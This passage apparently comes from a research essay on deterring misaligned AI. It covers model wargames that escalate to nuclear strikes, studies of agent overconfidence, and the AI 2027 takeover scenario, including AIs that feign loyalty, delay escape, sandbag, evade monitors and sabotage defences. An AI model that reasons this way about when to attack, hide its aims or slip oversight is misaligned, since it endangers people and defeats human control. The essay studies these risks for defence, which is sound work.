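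Each turn, the model first assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next move and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the higher option generally gained territory. A side that led by five points won outright.

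Different pairs of models played one scenario, a test of whether a country would stand by its allies. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis escalated to a threat against cities and ended in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. Since the scenario was the same, the difference came from the players or from chance. To judge whether overconfidence caused it, we need to know what the players believed, and their forecasts are the best record of their beliefs.

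### How well the models forecast each other

Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. In his main text, Payne gives these figures for the open-ended games, which had no deadline, but in his appendix he gives them for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because it lists about 650 forecasts, and the tournament's 329 turns with two players each would produce 658.

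The average error is hard to interpret because the ladder is uneven. Everything from standing still to all-out conventional war fits into 100 points, while a single step near the top can span more than 100. Failing to predict a few nuclear moves can therefore add more to the average than dozens of small mistakes. By a simpler measure, 66 per cent of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini.

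GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' behaviour were too mild by 43 points on average, and 11 per cent of them were too mild by 200 points or more. Gemini's forecasts were too harsh by 55 points, and Claude's showed almost no bias.

GPT-5.2 was by far the least aggressive of the three models in open-ended games, although it underrated its opponents' resolve the most. Its average move scored 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. A player who thinks an opponent is unlikely to fight may expect an attack to be easy, but may also see little need for one. Gemini showed the reverse pattern, and Payne suggests that it escalated partly because it saw threats that weren't there. Three models are too few to establish any relationship, but the tournament didn't reproduce the 2006 result in machines.

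### A lead lost on the eleventh turn

One scenario gave the players 12 turns to settle a standoff over a strategic territory. In a game against GPT-5.2, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11, about one point short of outright victory. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat but not carried it out. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, and that its past threats without action suggested something was holding it back from nuclear use, though desperation might override this restraint.

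Claude then forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, which scores 850, and won the game by knockout. Claude had mentioned the danger in its assessment but left it out of its forecast.

The format of the game may explain some of this. Each forecast had to be a single move, so a player that gave restraint a 60 per cent chance and a drastic threat 40 per cent would still have had to forecast restraint. A sensible player could forecast restraint and still prepare for the threat. Territory moved according to the gap between the two sides' choices, so the size of Claude's defeat suggests that it did not prepare.

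Gemini made similar mistakes against GPT-5.2 in two other games. In one, it wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, then forecast another threat (350), but GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before all-out attack (950). In the other, on turn 19 of 20, Gemini assumed that GPT-5.2 would again do less than it threatened and forecast a conventional offensive (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725).

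Both of those games ended in full nuclear war, but GPT-5.2 didn't choose it. In the simulation, any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally jumping one to three steps up the ladder, and such accidents raised both of GPT-5.2's choices to 1,000, the score for full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. Gemini's forecasts would have been far too low even without the accidents, because GPT-5.2's intended moves were already about 600 points above them.

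In all three games, the losing model assumed that an opponent that had held back so far would keep doing so. That assumption works on most turns, so a forecaster who relies on it can have a respectable average and still miss the move that decides the game. In the terms used earlier, the models lacked discrimination on the decisive moves. The tournament gives less evidence about their calibration, because Payne does not report whether their high-confidence forecasts came true more often than the others.

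Awareness of the problem didn't reliably help. In its game against itself, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation and that its analytical approach might make it overconfident, but on the same turn it threatened to destroy cities. It is uncertain how much such written reasoning influences a model's choices.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games and two of its six games with a deadline.

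GPT-5.2's behaviour changed along with its results. Its average move rose from 78 to 200. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances in deadline games but in only one of its six in open-ended games, counting both sides when it played itself. The change in results could be luck, since a split that uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. The change in nuclear use is much harder to attribute to chance.

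GPT-5.2's explanation for its attack fits the threshold formula well. It was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It wrote that there was no later turn to recover, that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, and that the alternative was certain defeat. It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The deadline had reduced the value of waiting (W), so attacking required no increase in confidence. The choice resembles Japan's in 1941 more than Russia's in 2022.

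For the same reason, the deadline games are relevant to an AI that expects its developers to shut it down soon. One model looked almost passive in open-ended games but became willing to take extreme risks when it faced a deadline, so a safety test with no time limit could have missed the behaviour. Claude and Gemini hardly changed, with Claude's average move going from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180. Both were already aggressive, so the deadline had less room to affect them, but the evidence for the effect still comes from a single model.

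It may not be an effect of deadlines alone, either. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming scripts. One said that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Another said that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership, and that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the time limit from the rest of the story. He would have to run each scenario with and without its deadline, keeping everything else the same.

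### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of them, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

Threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. In the 28 cases where a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued, the other side de-escalated on the next turn only 4 times. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") worked 27 per cent of the time, though some of those opponents might have backed down anyway.

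Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have left models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules and scripts may be a simpler explanation. Territory went to the side that chose the higher option, so conceding would nearly always have meant losing ground. Every game had a winner, and peace earned no reward. The scripts also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challengers.

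The students in the 2012 experiment did concede, in 40 of their 389 choices. But Johnson and colleagues had deliberately made conceding reasonably attractive, for example by letting a president who pulled troops out of Afghanistan concentrate on Iraq. Testing whether models are less willing than people to concede would require giving both the same script.

The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how a real AI system would value holding back. A misaligned AI might have some attractive alternatives to attacking, such as continuing to do useful work, while these games offered almost none.

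### Newer models and repeated runs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than the three in the tournament, as Payne expected. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger test with a very different design. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios for it about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, varied the wording and the country the decision-maker represented, then put every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The eight included GPT-5.2, newer versions of Claude and Gemini, and several Chinese models.

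In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent.

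These models look far more restrained than those in the tournament, where 95 per cent of games involved a tactical nuclear strike. Much of the gap arises because that figure counts games rather than choices. Payne's tables list 28 nuclear strikes that had a following turn, and the final turns of 21 games could have added at most 42 more, so between 4 and 11 per cent of about 650 choices were nuclear strikes. The rest of the gap may come from the format, because a long contest, unlike a single question, gives each side many chances to escalate in response to the other.

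Jensen and colleagues also tested pressure in the benchmark by adding sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. The additions raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of the eight models. This comparison is cleaner than the one between deadline and open-ended games, although it tests frightening wording rather than a time limit. It suggests that GPT-5.2's sudden change in the tournament was not a fluke, but that such changes are far from universal.

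The finding by Jensen and colleagues that is more awkward for the tournament is that models' answers often varied. When the same escalation question was asked five times, with only the order of the options changed, a model gave the same answer every time in just 43 per cent of cases. Chance probably matters more in a game of 20 turns, where one unusual move changes everything after it. The tournament had only 21 games across three models and seven scenarios, which makes it difficult to separate a model's usual behaviour from chance. That is too few games to justify labels such as "calculating hawk" for Claude and "madman" for Gemini.

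Variation of this kind is also a risk in itself, because deterring a system in a typical run is not enough when many copies of it face the same decision. If a system would choose to attack in 2 per cent of independent runs, the chance of at least one attack in 100 runs is about 87 per cent. A developer who ran the test five times would probably see no attacks.

### Misjudging resolve and misjudging defences

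All these models were playing roles. In the tournament, the prompt described one player as cautious and image-conscious, and the other as cunning, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style in each. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but weaker evidence of what any of them would do outside a story, with real people at risk and its own future at stake. A model might treat the crisis as fiction in which bold moves are expected, much as the volunteers in 2006 may have treated theirs as a game to win.

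The prompts also shaped how the models thought by requiring a forecast on every turn, a judgement of the player's own forecasting ability, and an explanation of how the chosen action fitted the forecast. A player that chose a milder action than it expected from its opponent had to explain why this was the best strategy, which may have discouraged mild actions. An AI system planning something on its own might never write down a forecast. If so, it could make worse mistakes than these, and researchers would be less likely to spot them.

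The largest difference between these games and biodefence is that the models misjudged the other side's willingness to fight, whereas a respirator or vaccine works the same way however determined its owner is. Every turn, the simulation told each player the balance of forces in percentages, including its share of conventional and nuclear power. The models therefore had little chance to misjudge the other side's strength, so the games provide almost no evidence about belief tracking (λ).

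However, the part of an epidemic response that forms only after an attack begins depends on the defenders' determination. An attacker could underrate it much as Claude and Gemini underrated GPT-5.2 and the FSB underrated Ukrainians. This is only an analogy, but it is a reasonable one for this part of a defence.

None of these experiments recorded the number on which the attack threshold depends, which is the attacker's own estimate of its chance of success. The volunteers in 2006 predicted their rank, the men in 2012 rated their chosen policy on a rough scale, and the language models forecast somebody else's next move. To learn whether an AI system overrates its own chances, researchers have to ask it for the probability that its attempt will succeed and then let it try. They have done this, but on tasks much more ordinary than a nuclear crisis.

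## AI agents asked to predict their own success

Researchers test whether a language model overrates itself by showing it a task, asking for the probability that it will succeed, having it try, and comparing the prediction with the result. Many of these experiments use AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files over many steps. Most of the tasks involve programming, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

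### How researchers score the predictions

Suppose an agent estimates its chances of completing five tasks at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent, and completes only the first and third. Its average estimate was 70 per cent but it completed 40 per cent of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Researchers measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher prediction, with ties counting as half. This share is called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A perfect ranking scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. The agent's two successes and three failures make six pairs. The success had the higher prediction in every pair except the one where the task at 70 worked and the task at 80 didn't, so the agent scores 5/6, or 0.83.

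An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Subtracting 30 points from each of the five predictions removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. The planner in the first section that gave every plan a 30 per cent chance was not overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.5. Deterrence depends mainly on the level of the predictions, because an attacker compares its estimated chance of success with a threshold. An attacker that ranked its plans well but overestimated their chances would know which plan was best, but might go ahead even when that plan was likely to fail.

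### Coding contracts that cost money to fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) report three experiments on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. In the first, the models predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The researchers warned them in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families did not show this trend.

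The second experiment added a penalty for failure. A model received nine contract offers in turn, each for writing one program, and could accept or decline each offer. It earned $1 for each accepted program that passed its tests and lost $1 for each that failed. With success worth 1, failure −1 and declining 0, the threshold formula gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.5. To maximise average profit, a model should therefore accept any contract that it is more likely than not to complete.

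Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, so accepting every contract would break even on average, as would declining every one. Each model had access to its earlier attempts, their results and its running profit.

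All the models kept predicting success rates above 50 per cent, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its decisions, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, and it made money. It had stopped accepting the contracts it rated less likely to succeed, though it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

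The researchers also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their stated odds. For each level of profit, they looked for a cut-off in the odds above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The choices were roughly rational given the stated odds, but those odds were too high.

A model that gives an unsolvable contract a 75 per cent chance of success has an expected gain of 50 cents by its own estimate, but loses a dollar. Its believed odds (q) are above the threshold and its true odds (p) are below it, which is how deterrence fails through false belief. The model declines contracts that it rates as unlikely to succeed, so it is neither indifferent to losing nor knowingly gambling. With an accurate estimate, it would have declined this one too. If an AI system weighed an attack in the same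 way, better information about its chances could deter it.

Risk aversion offset some of the overconfidence. The models' thresholds for accepting a contract were generally above a 50 per cent chance of success, as if they weighted losses more heavily than gains. Suppose a loss counts three times as much as a gain. The threshold is then 75 per cent, and a model that overestimates its chances by 20 points will decline a contract with a true 50 per cent chance of success, because its estimate is only 70 per cent. This caution also explains how a modest fall in Sonnet 3.5's predictions could lead to a large fall in the number of contracts it accepted.

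It would be unwise to rely on an AI considering an attack to be as cautious. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may explain some of their caution. Most of the models also became less risk-averse once they had lost more than about two dollars, although none became risk-seeking.

### Do models act on the odds they state?

The finding that the models chose rationally is weaker than it sounds. They gave their odds of success and then their decision in the same reply, so they may have made the decision agree with the odds. Barkan and colleagues also showed that each model's choices were consistent with preferring more money to less, but any set of cut-offs strictly between 0 and 100 per cent would pass that check.

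Other evidence is mixed. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI self-correction, cites a finding that models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions to leave a question unanswered, even when the penalties for error made that the best choice. It also cites evidence that models' internal representations of confidence do drive such decisions. These findings are compatible if a model has an internal measure of its chances but reports it inaccurately.

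Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for an internal measure of this kind without asking models to state odds. Each of 17 models saw how a simulated teammate had done on 50 questions, then chose whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. Some models tended to pass on the questions they would have got wrong, even after he controlled for how hard the questions looked. The effect was weak and varied between sets of questions, but it was stronger in newer models. An AI system's actions may therefore reflect slightly better self-knowledge than its stated odds do.

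### Confidence during a long task

A planner can also revise its estimate of success after it has started. In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified test set. After every command, the model estimated its chance of success. Most of the models did not get better at estimating as they got to know each problem, although the researchers had expected them to.

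The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they went on to complete, but it also rose, more slowly, on repairs they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The first two experiments turned off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, because a model could have used it to solve a short task before making its prediction. The third experiment allowed it, and the models that reasoned were no better at predicting their success than those that didn't.

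*Last Step Matters* (2026) compared several signs of uncertainty, including stated confidence, in five models doing long research tasks on the web. According to its subtitle, early uncertainty "cannot predict failure in long-horizon agents". If this holds for other long projects, an AI that began an attack because it overestimated its chance of success might not realise its mistake in time to call it off.

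### What changed when agents looked for faults

Moscow's planners in 2022 seem never to have asked anyone independent to find flaws in their plan. An AI agent can at least ask another copy of itself. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on 100 software tasks harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work. Some of the copies that reviewed the finished work were told to look for faults before giving an estimate.

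| Model | Actual success | Predicted before starting | Predicted on ordinary review | Predicted after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

After seeing the finished code, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a success rate of 77 per cent, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. Its predictions before starting were even higher and barely distinguished harder tasks from easier ones. For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower on ordinary review than before the work began, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was.

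Telling reviewers to look for faults lowered their predictions by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a one-line repair failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 per cent chance of working because it looked sensible. A reviewer told to find problems gave it 25 per cent, having noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information.

Some of the improvement came from general pessimism. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successful and failed work, so searching for faults did not help it distinguish the two. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failed work, which suggests they found real faults, but the difference could be due to chance.

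Copies that watched the work in progress usually became less confident as it went on, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude estimated its chance of success at 17 per cent on average, below its actual success rate of 27 per cent. The same model can therefore overestimate its chances at one stage and underestimate them at another.

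A second opinion from another company's model may be of little use. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models agreed before starting on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. An AI planning an attack could ask copies of itself or other models to review its plan, but they might all be wrong in the same direction.

### Results from newer models

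Two of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested have since had more capable successors, which might be better at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on 189 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a server. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier set of tasks and 15 on the harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

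On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88 per cent chance of success. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself only an 18 per cent chance, but when it later reviewed 32 of its attempts, it judged 31 successful when only one was. Russian commanders made a similar mistake when they assumed that an action had succeeded because their troops had carried it out.

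The smaller gap for GLM-5.2 is mildly encouraging, but it was the only large model in the comparison. It also succeeded more often than the other models, completing 73 per cent of its tasks, so it could overestimate its success rate by at most 27 percentage points.

The largest gap between predicted and actual success in a recent model comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. They removed 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them. For the remaining 87, the model's predicted chance of success averaged 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3 per cent.

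The model was better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them (AUROC 0.71) than at estimating that chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems for which it had put its chance of success at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a full proof.

Faulty marking can't explain this gap. In coding tests, a grader that rejects correct programs makes accurate predictions look inflated. Here, the model did not claim to have solved any of the problems counted as failures, and proof-checking software verified the nine successes.

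Selection explains some of this overconfidence, though. The model chose the problems itself, so the list would tend to include those whose difficulty it had underestimated, just as the 50 leaders who attacked in the earlier example were the ones who had guessed too high. This makes the study more relevant to deterrence, because an attacker also acts only on plans it rates above its threshold. Its errors on those plans therefore matter more than its average error.

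*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can manage their time and found that they usually overestimated how long a task would take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. In one of its preliminary studies, GPT-5.5's predicted times were about four times the actual ones. This is only weak evidence against overconfidence, because an agent that underestimates its speed may still overestimate its chance of success.

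In the worked example from the first section, hardening had cut the true odds of success to 5 per cent, and an attacker with a tolerable alternative had a threshold of 40 per cent. If it overestimated its odds by 15 percentage points, as GLM-5.2 did on the harder tasks, it would put them at 20 per cent and hold back. An overestimate of 51 points, like GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's, would put them at 56 per cent and lead it to attack. An attacker expecting to be shut down soon had a threshold of 10 per cent, so either error would lead it to attack. Nobody knows whether errors on code or proofs would carry over to an attack, so these figures only show which sizes of error would be dangerous.

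### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Developers may be able to train some of the overconfidence away. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that acted in a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step it stated its confidence that it would complete the task. Once the result was known, each statement earned a reward of

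1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Under this reward, an agent earns the highest average reward by honestly reporting its chance of success. If the true chance is 20 per cent, an agent that says 20 per cent earns 0.84 on average, while one that says 80 per cent earns 0.48.

Hathidara measured calibration error by sorting the statements into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the bands. Training reduced this error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

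Most of that improvement probably came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, and only about 6 per cent of its steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that predicted 6 per cent every time would have had almost no calibration error, without using any information about individual tasks.

However, the trained agent did become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Its AUROC at the first step, before it had received any feedback from the simulation, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It did not become better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, although there was some improvement on this in a second simulation, of text adventures. Recognising a hopeless task is the more useful skill for deterrence, because the attacker has to decide whether to try at all.

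The method depends on the agent making many attempts with known results. A developer can run thousands of household tasks, but no comparable record exists for attacks on a protected population. An agent might learn from coding and household tasks to be modest about its abilities in general, or it might learn only how often it fails at those tasks. Hathidara trained and tested the agent within the same simulations, so the results don't show which of these happens.

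Better calibration can also help an attacker. Barkan and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge currently limits several of the ways an AI could cause harm, because a system that can't tell what it is capable of will misjudge when to act. For example, a system trying to evade its monitors would do better if it knew which attempts they would catch. Calibration prevents doomed attacks on strong defences, but it also helps an attacker recognise weak ones. Training for accurate confidence therefore makes most sense alongside stronger defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed.

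### Better at judging the world than themselves?

An attacker's odds depend on the world as well as on its own ability, and AI systems have become good at forecasting events. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest entered mostly by people. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with outstanding forecasting records were still ahead of the best language models in October 2025, but their lead was shrinking. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

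The best reason to doubt that an AI would misjudge biodefences is that a system that can estimate the chance of an election result or a ceasefire from public information might also be able to estimate how well a country would cope with an epidemic. Its belief tracking (λ) could then be high even if it overrated its own skill.

That would not guarantee deterrence, because an attacker that overrates its own skill may attack even after taking every improvement in the defences into account, as in the worked example.

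Some evidence suggests that models know little about themselves that an outsider couldn't work out. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes tests in which models predicted how they would behave. When a model saw a record of its own past behaviour, the correlation between its predictions and what it did was 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. When a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted that behaviour from the same records, the correlation was 0.28. An AI system might therefore judge itself better by studying its past results as an outsider would.

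An AI system considering a kind of attack it had never tried would have no past results to study. Forecasting contests cover events such as elections, for which there are polls and many earlier cases. There would be much less information about a first attack on a hardened population, so success in these contests is only modest evidence that an AI would correctly estimate the attack's chance of success.

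### What nobody has tested

None of these studies concerns biology. Software tasks give quick, clear feedback, and the software doesn't respond to what the agent does, while people in an epidemic do. The only penalties for failure were the loss of imaginary dollars or a low score. There appears to be no published test of how accurately AI systems judge the strength of a defence.

The tests also assume that the agent reports its odds honestly, and an AI planning an attack might not. It could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues note that overconfidence would make this harder to hide. Suppose an overconfident model wants to score 50 per cent and deliberately fails half the questions it thinks it can answer. It will also fail some of the others by accident and score well below its target.

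The results from Suvarna and colleagues come closest to measuring belief tracking, because they show how far predictions fell when the tasks got harder. Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rate was about 20 points lower on the harder set, and its average prediction was about 17 points lower. For all three models, predictions fell roughly 80 to 90 per cent as much as success rates did. If an AI tracked defences that well, λ would be 0.8 to 0.9. In the worked example, that is easily enough to deter an attacker with a tolerable alternative, but not quite enough for one that expects to be shut down soon.

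Those models had read a description of each task, so they could see much of what made it hard. Even with that information, models can be bad at predicting how long a task will take. In the preliminary studies by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for most programs they had to write. When one program took four times as long as another, their forecast for the longer one was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. In a later study with newer models, giving GPT-5.6 Sol more information about a program made its forecasts longer but no more accurate.

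Researchers could measure λ more directly with a harmless contest, such as a strategy game. An agent would predict its chance of winning before and after its opponent became stronger. In some rounds the researchers would show it the evidence of the improvement, in others they would only tell it about the improvement, and in the rest they would do neither. For each condition, λ would be the change in the agent's predicted chance of winning divided by the change in how often it won.

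## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over whether a misaligned AI would attack too early

An AI system that overestimates its chances of a successful attack does no harm as long as it keeps waiting for better odds. AI 2027 is a fictional forecast that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, misaligned AI systems wait nearly three years before killing almost everyone with a biological attack. People who write about AI risk disagree about whether real systems would wait that long.

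### How the scenario ends

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is secretly working against the company. Researchers find signs of this, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. (In the other ending OpenBrain slows down, and people stay in control.)

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government and strikes a deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces both. By 2030 Consensus-1 runs a vast robot economy, and people are in the way of its expansion. It attacks in mid-2030, and drones kill the few survivors.

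When Consensus-1 attacks, its true odds of winning (p) and its believed odds (q) are both close to 1, so it hasn't misjudged its chances. The AIs' earlier decisions to wait are more relevant to deterrence. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility as long as it seems loyal. Agent-5 thinks it could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps giving advice. Consensus-1 waits even longer, because its chance of winning rises as it gathers power.

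### Would the defences have kept up?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world capable of this could also protect itself far better against disease. He guesses that cleaner air, early warning and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 10 to 20.

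Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already held a powerful position from attempting such an attack. He doesn't claim that people would come through unharmed, and he thinks deterrence requires much less than that.

Under the threshold formula, the more an AI values its existing power, the smaller the risk of failure needed to deter it from attacking. Suppose Consensus-1 values victory at 100, its existing power at 95 and a failed attack at 0. Its attack threshold (q*) is then 0.95, so a one-in-ten chance of failure is enough to deter it. If it valued its existing power at only 40, as in the earlier worked example, the same chance of failure would not deter it.

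His argument also depends on someone other than Consensus-1 running the defences. He sets three conditions: local authorities that the AI doesn't control must provide physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control public debate so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments when he reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could defeat any particular plan of attack, including a biological one, but he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. He thinks the leading companies would probably have merged with their competitors or crushed them, and that even a six-month lead might be too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one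 another, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he thinks aligning it would delay that company by more than three months.

If the misaligned AI does most of the world's research, it can also sabotage the defences. Kokotajlo imagines it funding many impressive defensive projects but leaving out the ones that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggests that human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that employees who suspected the AI could persuade enough colleagues, because there could always be an innocent reason for it to rank projects differently.

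Kokotajlo concedes that events would probably be messier than the scenario, and he can imagine a long war instead of a single decisive strike. But he thinks Consensus-1 would win that war, because by then it would control the armies of robots built in the United States and China.

This weakens Buterin's argument for a reason unrelated to medicine. The prospect of partial failure deters an AI only if that failure would leave the AI worse off. If a failed biological attack led to a war that the AI would probably win, failure might be worth 80 to it instead of 0. Its threshold for attacking would then fall from 0.95 to (95 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 0.75, and a one-in-ten chance of failure would no longer deter it.

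Buterin and Kokotajlo both discuss a superintelligence that can accurately estimate its odds of a successful attack. They disagree about what those odds would be and who would control the defences. A false belief about the odds is more likely in the weaker systems that would come earlier.

### The argument that a capable AI would wait

The scenario's AIs are patient, which reflects a common argument against expecting premature attacks. An AI able to plan an attack on humanity must be good at predicting the consequences of its actions, so it should be able to tell whether the attack would work. If the odds are poor, it will wait, because it can expect to grow stronger and a failed attempt would get it shut down.

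*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states bluntly that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." The page allows that a much less intelligent AI could cause a warning shot, meaning a disaster that alerts people to a danger without destroying them.

An AI might have few opportunities to launch a harmful attack that fails, because it would have to be capable enough to hurt a lot of people but not capable enough to win. AI systems could pass through this range in a few months, and those within it might recognise that they cannot yet win and hold back.

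Stronger defences raise the level of ability an AI needs to win. They also raise the level it needs to do serious harm, because a clumsy attempt on a protected population does less damage. The dangerous range lies between these two levels, so whether stronger defences leave more or fewer systems in it depends on which level rises further. Nobody has estimated either.

### Faulty systems move first

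The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that premature attacks are likely. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player charges into battle while his teammates are still planning. The first attack will come from whichever system first believes it is ready, whereas most writing on AI risk focuses on the most capable system.

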